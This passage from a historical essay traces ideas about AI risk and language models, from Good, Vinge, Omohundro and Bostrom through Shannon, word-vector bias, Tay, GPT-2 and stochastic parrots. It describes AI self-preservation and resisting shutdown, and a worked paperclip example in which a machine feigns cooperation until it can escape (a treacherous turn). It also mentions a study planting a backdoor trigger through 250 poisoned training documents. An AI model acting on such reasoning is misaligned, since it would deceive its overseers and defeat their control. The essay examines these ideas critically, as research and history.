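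Good had thought about a similar problem in 1970, five years after his essay on the ultraintelligent machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog, 2012) quotes Good's answer to people who proposed to keep a hand on the power switch. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. Good concluded that people had to monitor the machine's motivation.

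Vinge also criticised the idea of building rules into the machine, as in Asimov's stories. He thought rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous machines. He thought a ban would fail too, because whoever obeyed it would lose to someone who didn't. Much the same economic argument had already appeared in Butler's fictional treatise.

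The argument against confinement is the stronger of the two. It doesn't depend on any particular method of escape, because a confined machine would have time to find one its keepers hadn't thought of. But they could give the machine less information or run it more slowly. The argument against rules is little more than an assertion. Safety can make a product more useful, as brakes let people drive faster, and governments have sometimes given up weapons that would have given them an advantage.

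Both arguments also depend on the machine wanting something that people don't want it to have. Vinge supplied this motive by asking readers to imagine themselves in the locked house. A person would naturally want to leave, but that doesn't explain why a machine would.

### Moravec, Kurzweil and the charge of religion

Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist whose forecast of 2030 matched the latest date Vinge expected, had estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer programs that process images in a similar way. He put the retina at about a billion calculations a second and scaled this up to about ten trillion for the whole brain. In *Mind Children* he admitted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but said we had little choice about building them. In the passage that lukeprog quotes, he argued that some virus, asteroid or other disaster will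 sooner or later destroy any culture that stops growing, so people need machines to make theirs larger and more competent. He regarded the machines as our children and was fairly content for them to succeed us.

Ray Kurzweil, an engineer and inventor, brought the idea to a mass audience with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted how much computing power $1,000 had bought over the previous century and extended the curve into the future. He expected a machine to match human intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity in 2045. He was much more optimistic than Vinge, largely because he expected people to merge with their machines. In 2002 he had bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass Turing's test by 2029.

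Critics have often answered that the singularity is a religion, with prophets, a date, gods, and the promise of eternal life. Popular Science calls it "the rapture for nerds", a phrase the novelist Ken MacLeod had used in 1998. A science fiction writer proposed the idea, and science fiction writers habitually skip over how the machine becomes intelligent, as Vinge did with the Mailman. On this account, believers do the same when they assume that enough computing power will somehow produce a mind.

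The resemblance to prophecy is real, but it is better evidence of why people find the idea attractive than of whether it is true. Unlike most prophets, Vinge said what we should expect to see if he was wrong, and Moravec gave numbers that other people could check. The objection about computing power is much stronger, because a fast computer still needs a program, and neither Vinge nor Moravec could say how anyone would write it. Kurzweil's curve measures growth in computing power, which people know how to produce, but his date also depends on a program that they didn't know how to write.

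But the article's own evidence now looks weak. It includes the forecast that Darrach probably wrongly attributed to Minsky. The article also quotes the novelist and technologist Ramez Naam, who said "we're just building better and better specialized systems", which was a fair description of AI in 2014. Since then companies have built language models that can translate, write programs and play chess (not always well), though no one designed them specifically for any of these tasks.

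### How researchers came to say AGI

In 1997 the physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on nanotechnology. He defined it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can take a person's place in essentially any industrial or military operation. He added that such a system need not be "conscious". Gubrud cited Vinge, but he mainly feared what people would do with these systems. He thought an army that no longer needed soldiers or factory workers could expand without delay and would have no troops who could refuse to fight. Rival states would then feel pressure to strike first.

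The phrase didn't catch on, and other people later invented it again. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at or above the human level. They had planned to call it *Real AI*, a title bound to annoy researchers who worked on other kinds of AI. Goertzel asked friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

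Kurzweil was already using "strong AI" for roughly the same thing. Goertzel objected that the term implied existing programs were weak, which seemed rude to their makers and odd when one of them had beaten the world chess champion. He also objected that philosophers already used it for Searle's thesis about minds. Goertzel misstates that thesis as the view that we should credit a system with a mind if it behaves as if it had one, and his slip illustrates why researchers wanted a new term. With one, they could discuss what a machine would be able to do without first settling whether it would understand anything.

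The new term was hardly respectable. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people who talked about building real thinking machines were taken for nutcases. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, an annual conference named after Vinge's idea. According to an account carried by SPE, an engineering society, he stalled mid-sentence before he could bring himself to say "AGI" on stage. That year he, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind. TIME reports that the company set out to build AGI and use it to solve humanity's problems.

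### Yudkowsky on evidence from stories

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000, helped to organise the Summit. He spent much of his time trying to separate the Summit's subject from the films. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, people responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

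Yudkowsky argued that people who reason from films know they are fiction but still use them as if they were a sample of possible futures, when a writer has invented and selected every event to make a good story. A forecaster can give an event a 20 percent chance, but a storyteller has to decide whether it happens. The storyteller also has to fill in details, and each one makes the whole story less probable. If a plot depends on ten independent developments and each has an 80 percent chance, the chance that all ten occur is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. However, the detailed version feels more likely to the audience because it is easier to picture.

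Stories can still be useful. Wiener took his talisman from one and Good took an objection from another, but neither argument depends on its story. Yudkowsky's rule also applies to people who dismiss the subject. Someone who rejects the singularity because a novelist thought of it is drawing a conclusion about machines from facts about fiction, just like someone who fears it because of *The Terminator*.

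### Omohundro's chess robot

Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, tried to work out what a machine would want, starting from the idea of having a goal at all. He presented the argument in 2008 at the first conference on AGI. Another speaker had finished a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. According to Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009), Omohundro replied that even chess robots could be harmful.

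Omohundro (2008) supposes that a robot wants only to win at chess, can plan in the real world, and can improve itself. It will try to make its preferences consistent, because a robot that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would pay for one exchange after another and end up with what it started with, but less money. It will want to keep its goal, because it would win fewer games if it cared about something else. It will protect itself, because it can't win games if it is destroyed. It will also want resources. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) mentions computing power, and money for chess books and tutors, and adds that the robot might make copies of itself and spread them out, so that losing one would matter less.

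Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", a slightly unfortunate word because it suggests hunger or fear. He meant that such behaviour is useful for almost any goal, and that the robot will behave this way unless somebody designs it not to. He also allowed for exceptions, such as systems that would change their own goals. His argument gives Vinge's prisoner a reason to leave the house if he could get more done outside, whether or not he hates captivity.

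Thomas J. Ryan had described much of this behaviour thirty years earlier in his novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977). In lukeprog's summary, a program spreads through computer networks, tries to survive and acquire resources, and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Omohundro added a reason to expect such behaviour from machines otherwise unlike P1.

Omohundro's conclusion is about machines that can plan in the real world, where being unplugged could disrupt their plans. Chess programs have played better than any human for years, and none has stolen money. They choose among legal moves and have no representation of banks, money or their own plugs. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing AI of the kind we already have, and considers the fear misguided. That is right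 about chess programs, but they show only that a machine can play superb chess without being able to plan in the real world.

### Bostrom's two theses

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, separated the argument into two claims in his paper "The Superintelligent Will" (2012). The *orthogonality thesis* says that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* says that certain intermediate aims would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. These aims include surviving, keeping the same final goal, improving technology and acquiring resources.

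The orthogonality thesis rests on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. For example, a planner might consider many plans, predict the result of each, score those results, and carry out the plan with the highest score. If an engineer replaces the scoring rule, the machine predicts and searches just as well as before but may choose a different plan, and nothing in the search corrects the new rule.

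One can object that a really intelligent being would see that its goal was stupid and drop it. This is plausible if any sufficiently intelligent mind will discover moral facts, and if discovering them is enough to make it act on them. Bostrom can accept the first condition, because a machine might know exactly what people consider right, and even predict their disgust, while its score depended on something else. The objection succeeds only if moral knowledge moves every possible mind to act, and the existence of clever, well-informed criminals suggests that it doesn't always move human ones.

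Goertzel has rejected the thesis more bluntly, telling the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* that it is "a very dishonest and misleading idea". He thinks a superintelligence may well converge on compassionate values even if it starts out "kind of nasty", though he admits he hasn't quite managed to convince himself of this. "Misleading" is partly fair, because the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and people often quote it as if it were about which are likely. Engineers don't pick goals at random, and a machine that learns from people might acquire many of their values along with their knowledge. The thesis removes one reason for confidence, the belief that intelligence by itself will make a machine good, but it doesn't establish how likely disaster is.

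The convergence thesis does make a prediction, so it needs more conditions. A Medley of Potpourri's *Instrumental convergence* (2020) states one, that the final goal has no limit. Its example is a computer that is told to solve a very hard mathematical problem and might turn the whole Earth into computing equipment to improve its chances. Survival is also useless for some goals, such as switching oneself off. An agent can often get resources more easily by trade than by force, as most people and companies do, at least when others are strong enough to resist.

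### The paperclip machine

Bostrom had published his best-known example in 2003. In it, someone gives a superintelligence the goal of making paperclips, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The silly goal is useful because readers are unlikely to blame the machine's behavior on ambition or revenge.

A smaller version with invented numbers shows the reasoning. A factory owner runs a machine that makes a million paperclips a year, and he plans to switch it off after ten years. Its score is the total number of paperclips it ever makes. If it cooperates, it will make 10 million. If it escapes the owner's control, it can make 1,000 million, but if it tries and fails, he will switch it off at once and it will make none. If its chance of success is *p*, trying to escape yields *p* × 1,000 million paperclips on average, which is more than 10 million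 whenever *p* is above 1 percent.

The machine's score doesn't include its own survival or its owner. The machine resists him because he is about to reduce the number of paperclips, and it would resist for the same reason if he decided to have it make staples instead. It may fully understand that he never wanted 1,000 million paperclips, but his wishes aren't part of the score.

While *p* is below 1 percent, the same machine cooperates. It works hard, passes every test, and behaves as if it shared its owner's aims. If it becomes more capable and *p* rises to 2 percent, it turns against him, although its goal hasn't changed. Bostrom later called this a *treacherous turn*. This possibility makes testing much less reassuring, because good behaviour in a weak machine is consistent with both a harmless goal and a dangerous one.

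Suppose the owner sees the problem and sets a limit, so that the machine scores 1 if it makes at least 10 million paperclips and 0 if it doesn't. If it cooperates, it has a 99 percent chance of reaching the target, since there might be a fire. It now has a reason to rebel only if a rebellion has more than a 99 percent chance of success. Critics of the paperclip story are therefore right that a modest goal makes a much safer machine. But a machine powerful enough to be almost certain of winning would still take over the factory to guard against the fire.

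All of these results follow from the assumption that the machine maximises a fixed score and considers every means of raising it. But a learning system can pick up a collection of habits that no single score describes, and it might never consider escape. Nobody in 2014 knew how a superintelligence would be built, so nobody could say how well the assumption would fit it.

### The dispute of 2014 and 2015

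Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014 and became a bestseller, which is unusual for a dense work of philosophy from a university press. Elon Musk recommended it in August and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race.

The following month the Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large risks from technology, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Its thousands of signatories included Hassabis, Hawking, Musk and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. The letter was milder than the news coverage of it and didn't predict a catastrophe. The accompanying list of research questions dealt mostly with jobs, law, and the reliability and security of ordinary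 software, with some paragraphs on superintelligence. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that summer it awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects.

Many researchers thought the alarm was absurd. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in November 2014 that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. The psychologist Steven Pinker accused the pessimists of projecting alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence, and pointed out that evolution gave people their wish to dominate, whereas engineers design machines.

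Pinker's criticism applies to Skynet, but Bostrom deliberately avoided it by describing a paperclip machine that has no wish to dominate. The words "evil" and "malevolent" likewise describe the uprising story. With his joke, Ng also argued that the danger is too distant to be worth working on now. Russell answered that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Companies were already trying to build AGI, whereas nobody was trying to overpopulate Mars. Ng could still reply that engineers can't design a safety system for a machine without knowing how it will work.

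An earlier survey helps show whether Ng was speaking for his field. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to four groups. They asked when there would be an even chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and how likely such machines were to eventually lead to an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Replies | Median date for an even chance | Average probability of catastrophe |
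|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy of AI | 43 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom summarised the result as about a one in three chance that the development would be bad or extremely bad. But 72 of the 170 replies came from people from the AGI conferences, who were the most worried group. Only 31 percent of those invited replied, and people who found the subject ridiculous may have been less likely to do so. Even so, the most cited researchers who replied gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 8 percent, which is high for such a large catastrophe.

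Katja Grace, who had found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison, led a larger survey in 2016. She and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would have an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Grace's team also showed some respondents a passage in which Russell argued that a highly capable machine with a slightly wrong goal would be dangerous. About 70 percent of them thought the argument raised at least a moderately important problem, but 63 percent thought that problem was less valuable to work on at the time than others in the field.

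## How machines came to learn from human text, and what people feared from it (1948–2026)

The makers of a language model start by training it on a large collection of human writing, whereas the owner of Bostrom's paperclip machine gives it a goal. The model learns from whatever people happened to write. Long before anyone could build such a machine, novelists had imagined an artificial being that educates itself by reading.

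### Frankenstein's creature and other readers

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the creature lives in a hovel beside a family's cottage and learns to speak by listening to them. In the woods he finds Milton's *Paradise Lost*, part of Plutarch's *Lives* and Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*. Nobody has told him about fiction, so he reads all three as true histories. He learns gloom from Goethe, and reading Plutarch leads him to prefer peaceful lawgivers to conquerors. He thinks he owes this preference to the gentle family, and that he would have felt differently if he had first met a young soldier "burning for glory and slaughter".

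Frankenstein's creature looks for someone like himself in Milton's Paradise Lost. He first compares himself to Adam, who also had no parents, but Adam was happy and had his creator's care. Satan seems a closer match, because the creature too feels envy when he watches other people's happiness. He then reads Frankenstein's laboratory journal, left in the pocket of a coat he had taken, and learns how much his body had disgusted his maker.

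The books don't make Shelley's creature violent. After reading them, he spends months planning to introduce himself to the family, and he kills nobody until after their son has beaten him with a stick and they have abandoned him. His idea of himself comes from both what he has read and how people treat him, and the way people treat him does more harm.

Radius, the robot in Čapek's play *R.U.R.* who wants to be master over people, is also a reader. Helena has him put in the library so that he can "read everything, understand everything" and show the world that robots are our equals. He concludes that people are weaker and less skilful than robots and do nothing but talk. Čapek doesn't say which books, if any, led him to this view. Dr. Gall had also given him a better brain, so his reading may not be the cause.

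The Polish writer Stanisław Lem came closer to the method engineers later used, which was to have the machine read human text. In a story from *The Cyberiad*, published in Polish in 1965, a robot inventor named Trurl wants to build a machine that writes poetry. In the English translation (Lem, 1974), he collects 820 tons of books on cybernetics and 12,000 tons of poetry and reads them himself. He realises that the program in a poet's head came from the poet's civilisation, which an earlier civilisation had programmed in turn, so he would have to repeat the history of the universe to get the program he needs. Rybicki (2021), in *simply artificial*, a post to a scholars' mailing list, calls this a prescient irony about deep learning.

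### Shannon's guessing games

Other imaginary writing machines wrote without reading any text. In Roald Dahl's "The Great Automatic Grammatizator" (1953), the frustrated writer Adolph Knipe builds a computer that arranges words by the rules of grammar, as Open Culture's *When Roald Dahl Wrote a Story Predicting the Rise of ChatGPT* (2026) recounts. Real programs worked this way too. McCray's *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?* describes a program that Christopher Strachey wrote in Manchester at about the same time to fill love letters with random choices from some 70 words. Another program, Racter, generated a story that appeared in *Omni* in 1981. It chose words at random and strung them together using hand-written grammar.

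In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, asked how far engineers could shorten a message without losing any of it. This depends on how predictable the message is, so he treated English as a sequence of symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends on the ones before it. He then imitated English by choosing symbols at random, taking more of the preceding text into account with each attempt.

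| What each choice depends on | Sample |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with all 27 symbols equally likely | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ |
| The letter before | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE |
| The two letters before | IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT |
| The word before | THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER |

For the last sample, Shannon needed only a book, not a table of statistics. He could pick a word on a random page, turn to another page, read until the same word appeared, and write down the word that followed it. He would then look for that new word on another page and repeat the process. He stopped at pairs because the labour "becomes enormous at the next stage". A vocabulary of 10,000 words has 100 million possible pairs and a trillion possible triples, and most of the triples don't occur in any library, although many would be good English.

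Three years later Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, used a person as the predictor. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time and learned the correct letter after each wrong guess. He got 89 of 129 symbols right. The passage described a dim room with "a small oblong reading lamp". He missed the first three letters of "reading", then guessed the rest of that word and all of "lamp" without a mistake. He had to know what people are likely to find in a dim room to do this, since he couldn't have guessed those letters from letter frequencies alone.

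In another test, the subject saw about 100 letters of each passage before guessing the next one, and the first guess was right 80 times in 100. Someone who knows only the previous letter can guess right about 29 times in 100. Shannon estimated that with this much context, English carries roughly one bit per letter, so an ideal guesser would need about one yes-or-no question for each letter, compared with almost five if all 27 symbols were equally likely.

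Shannon was measuring English and had no plan to make a machine write it, but his test shows why prediction turned out to be so productive. Spelling and grammar can improve a person's guesses only so far. To do better, the guesser has to know something about the things the text describes, such as lamps.

### From counting to neural networks

Around 1990 Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM applied the idea to translation. To translate a French sentence *f*, their program looked for the English sentence *e* with the largest value of

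P(e) × P(f | e).

The first factor, which a language model provides, is the probability that anyone would write *e*. It lets the program reject word-for-word translations that no English speaker would write. The second is the probability that *f* would be the French for *e*. The team estimated both factors from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French, so nobody had to write down the rules of French.

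These programs still relied on counts of short runs of words, so they had trouble with any run that wasn't in their training text. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal described a neural network that got around this problem. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the lists as it learns to predict the next word, so words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar lists. A network trained on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom will then give a reasonable probability to one about a dog running in a room, even if the second sentence wasn't in its training text.

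In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a network that can draw on any earlier word in a passage when it predicts the next one. Almost all later chatbots use it or a network derived from it.

### What a model learns from a hundred stories

Suppose a corpus contains 100 stories in which someone tells an AI that they are about to switch it off. The stories are identical except for the last word, which is "resisted" in 70 and "agreed" in 30. A model has to give probability *q* to "resisted" and 1 − *q* to "agreed".

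Engineers train the model to reduce its *loss*, a penalty for bad predictions. For each word the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that gave the right word a probability of 1/2 pays one bit, and one that gave it 1/8 pays three. Over the 100 stories the average is

L(q) = −0.7 log₂ q − 0.3 log₂ (1 − q).

| Probability given to "resisted" | Average loss in bits |
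|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 2.00 |

The loss is smallest when the model gives resistance a probability of 0.7. A model that is almost sure of resistance does very well on 70 stories, but its loss is more than six bits on each of the other 30. Even the best model can't get its average loss below 0.88 bits, because the stories differ. Shannon called this minimum the entropy of a choice with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

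In practice, the training program goes through the text and adjusts the model a little at a time instead of solving this equation directly. In the usual design, a story of resistance pushes the model's score for "resisted" up in proportion to 1 − *q*, and a story of compliance pushes it down in proportion to *q*. If *q* is 0.5, the 70 stories of resistance push the score up by 70 × 0.5 = 35 and the 30 stories of compliance push it down by 30 × 0.5 = 15, so *q* rises. At 0.9, the pushes are 7 up and 27 down, so *q* falls. At 0.7, both are 21, so *q* stays the same.

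A real corpus hardly ever contains the same long passage with different endings, so the model can't just count endings and has to determine which other passages are relevant. Suppose 60 of the 100 stories are thrillers, with resistance in 57, and 40 are office comedies, with resistance in 13. A model that can distinguish the two genres will give resistance a probability of 0.95 in a thriller and about 0.33 in a comedy, which cuts its average loss from 0.88 bits to 0.54. The loss therefore rewards a model for working out what kind of text it is in, who is speaking, and what such a person would do next.

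The 0.7 also describes stories, not machines. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) points out that people mention heads more often than kidneys, though kidneys are no rarer. Writers have an obvious reason to prefer machines that resist, because the story ends if the machine agrees.

The story's outcome depends on how a program uses the estimate, too. If it draws the next word at random using the model's probabilities, the machine in the story resists 70 times in 100, but if it always takes the most likely word, the machine resists every time. Post-training also changes the probabilities. In 2025, researchers began running experiments to find out whether stories of this kind affect what a finished chatbot does.

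### Inherited prejudice

A model that lowers its loss by learning regularities will learn the ugly ones too. The best-known early demonstration is *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), by Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, a psychological experiment in which people sort words into pairs of categories. Most people are quicker when flowers are paired with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant ones than when the pairings are reversed.

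In place of people, Caliskan and her colleagues used word vectors, lists of about 300 numbers like those in Bengio's network. They took a ready-made set that other researchers had computed from 840 billion words of web text. The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar they are. For a word *w*, such as "rose", and two lists of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant), the association is

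s(w) = average cos(w, a) − average cos(w, b),

where *a* runs over list A and *b* over list B. The effect size, *d*, is the average of *s* for the flowers minus its average for the insects, divided by the standard deviation of *s* over all the flowers and insects together. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large.

| Association tested | d for people | d for word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers, rather than insects, with pleasant words | 1.35 | 1.50 |
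| European American, rather than African American, names with pleasant words | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male, rather than female, names with career over family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Maths, rather than arts, with male words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science, rather than arts, with male words | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns aren't comparable, as Caliskan and colleagues warn, because the second measures variation among words instead of among people. The 1.81 therefore shows that the male and female names differed consistently, but not that the web is more sexist than its readers. The researchers found every association they looked for, though they looked only where psychologists had already found one and published suitable word lists.

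One reply, that the vectors merely describe the world, is partly right. How strongly the vectors linked each of 50 occupations with women correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women working in it in the United States. But a fact about who does a job becomes a prejudice when a program uses it to sort applicants, and the association of African American names with unpleasant words reflects only how people write. Caliskan and her colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with nearly 5,000 identical CVs under different names. Applicants with European American names were 50 percent more likely to be offered an interview. In the vectors, the African American names from that experiment were more closely associated with unpleasant words than the European American names were.

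*A Bayesian approach* also criticises tests of this kind for using short word lists and leaving out neutral words as a control. Some of the gender lists have only eight words each, so a few odd words could shift the result a good deal. The earlier draft's title, given in CITP Blog's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, made the stronger claim that meanings learned from text "necessarily" contain human biases. The published title rightly drops that word, since finding a bias in every test doesn't prove that it has to be there.

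Lem came closer to this worry than any other writer who imagined machines that read, because his character Trurl sees that a poet's program comes from the poet's civilisation. Trurl doesn't wonder, though, whether all of that civilisation is worth copying.

Companies now use post-training to discourage open prejudice in language models, with partial success. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models the same remarks in African American English and in standard American English. Asked directly about African Americans, the models with the most post-training gave fairly positive descriptions. But when dialect was the only clue, these models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and sentenced them to death more often in imaginary murder trials. Post-training had apparently taught the models to avoid openly negative statements about a group without removing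 their negative associations with it.

### Tay and its teachers

Turing wanted his pupil machine to have one schoolmaster, but in March 2016 Microsoft let anyone on Twitter teach its chatbot Tay. Tay was meant for Americans aged 18 to 24, and its website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", as IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reported. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because 40 million people in China were using its similar chatbot XiaoIce.

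Tay appeared on a Wednesday and was posting racist and antisemitic messages within a day. Microsoft withdrew it, and *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that the company's head of research, Peter Lee, had apologised by Friday. Lee said some users had coordinated an attack that exploited a weakness Microsoft had overlooked, but he didn't identify the weakness.

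Some of Tay's worst messages were users' own words, because Tay would repeat a sentence if a user asked it to. The story people often tell, of an innocent machine that learned hatred from the internet, doesn't account for those messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting people and ended by generating offensive messages itself. Only the messages it generated itself are evidence of learning, and Microsoft didn't publish enough to show how many there were. Shelley's creature had a similar concern about learning from the wrong people, and was glad to have met a gentle family before a soldier.

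Most later chatbots don't change while they talk to people. Their makers finish training the model before release and use selected conversations, if any, to train the next one. This prevents an exact repeat of Tay, but a fixed model can still follow the text it is given. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler on X (formerly Twitter). xAI said a faulty update had made Grok too ready to echo the posts it was answering for 16 hours.

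Hostile users can also write text meant to end up in a model's training data. In October 2025 Anthropic and two British institutes reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. The number of documents needed hardly changed between models with 600 million parameters and models with 13 billion, although the larger ones were trained on far more clean text. Gibberish is a mild form of sabotage, and the result doesn't show that more harmful behavior would be as easy to plant.

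### GPT-2 and machine-made falsehood

OpenAI, a company founded in 2015 to build AGI safely, announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The company trained this language model on about eight million web pages linked to by users of the discussion site Reddit. To filter out low-quality pages, it used only links that had earned at least three points from other users. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, but it could continue almost any text people gave it. In the company's main example, GPT-2 continued a news report about unicorns in the Andes, adding quotations from an invented scientist and describing the unicorns as having four horns.

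The four horns illustrate the worry, because next-word prediction rewards a continuation that sounds like a news report, and nothing in the method checks whether it is true. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version at first. VentureBeat quoted OpenAI as saying that it staggered the later releases to "allow time for risk analyses" and to learn from the smaller models before releasing larger ones. The small model had 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reported that the full model, with about 1.5 billion, came out on 5 November.

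By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working examples. It added that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could build such a model without its help. Two recent Brown University graduates had already published their own copy of the full model that August.

Many researchers thought the caution was mainly good publicity. MIT Technology Review quoted Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who approved of the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, answered that anyone who succeeded in building AGI would need examples of how to handle dangerous research, and that researchers had to create them if history had none. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it implies that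 GPT-2 itself was partly a rehearsal. The nine months of gradual release also provided little evidence about later models, which were cheaper to use and much more convincing.

Dahl had foreseen the flood of machine-written text. In his story, Knipe's machine turns out mediocre stories by the dozen, and he sells them so cheaply that human writers can't compete. He then offers authors a "golden contract", which pays them to stop writing and lets him use their names. By the end, according to the website Roald Dahl Fans, the machine produces more than half of the fiction published in English. Knipe wants revenge on the magazines that rejected him, his boss wants money, and nobody in the story uses the machine for politics.

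So far the flood has also been mostly commercial. In 2023 Amazon limited authors who publish through its website to three new books a day, and by 2025 the ratings firm NewsGuard had counted more than 1,200 news sites that machines wrote with little human supervision. Many of these sites seem to exist to attract advertising. Propagandists use the models too. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had shut down five covert campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, and that none had gained a noticeably larger audience by using its tools. OpenAI has an interest in reporting this about its own product, and it can count only the campaigns it catches. The 2019 prediction was right at least about supply, since anyone can now produce convincing falsehoods in any quantity, but finding people to read and believe them still takes work.

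### Stochastic parrots

In March 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose title gave the sceptics their slogan. *Stochastic* means governed by chance. The paper described a language model as a system that strings words together according to their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". Google, where Gebru helped to lead a team on the ethics of AI, had asked for the paper to be withdrawn, and she lost her job in the dispute.

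"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that training large models uses a great deal of energy, and that the people who will suffer most from a warmer climate are the least likely to benefit from the models. It also argues that a corpus isn't representative just because it is huge. GPT-2's corpus came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 percent of American Reddit users in a 2016 survey were men. Nobody can say what is in a corpus that is too big for anyone to read.

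The argument about meaning is more philosophical. Bender and her colleagues held that readers supply the meaning of a machine's sentences, as ELIZA's users did, and will therefore trust what it writes too readily. Čapek had already joked about the same complaint. His character Domin says the robots remember everything, never think of anything new, and would make fine university professors.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a system trained only on sequences can represent what the sequences are about. They trained a small transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. They then trained a second program to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity, and it did so with few errors. When they altered that activity to match a different position,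 the transformer predicted moves that were legal in the new position.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network only knows which moves tend to follow which. It had built something that works as a board, because keeping track of the board is the best way to predict the moves. But Othello has only 64 squares, and the list of moves is a complete record of the game, while text leaves out most of what people know about hunger or rain. The experiment shows that prediction can produce a model of the world, but not how good that model is outside a game. It also doesn't answer Searle, who would say that the network has shuffled symbols for a board it doesn't understand.

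Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied with a joke in December 2022: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". The Italian novelist Italo Calvino had made a similar point in a 1967 lecture. According to McCray, Calvino saw writing as a game of combining words by rules, and thought that an author whose work is going well is a "writing machine".

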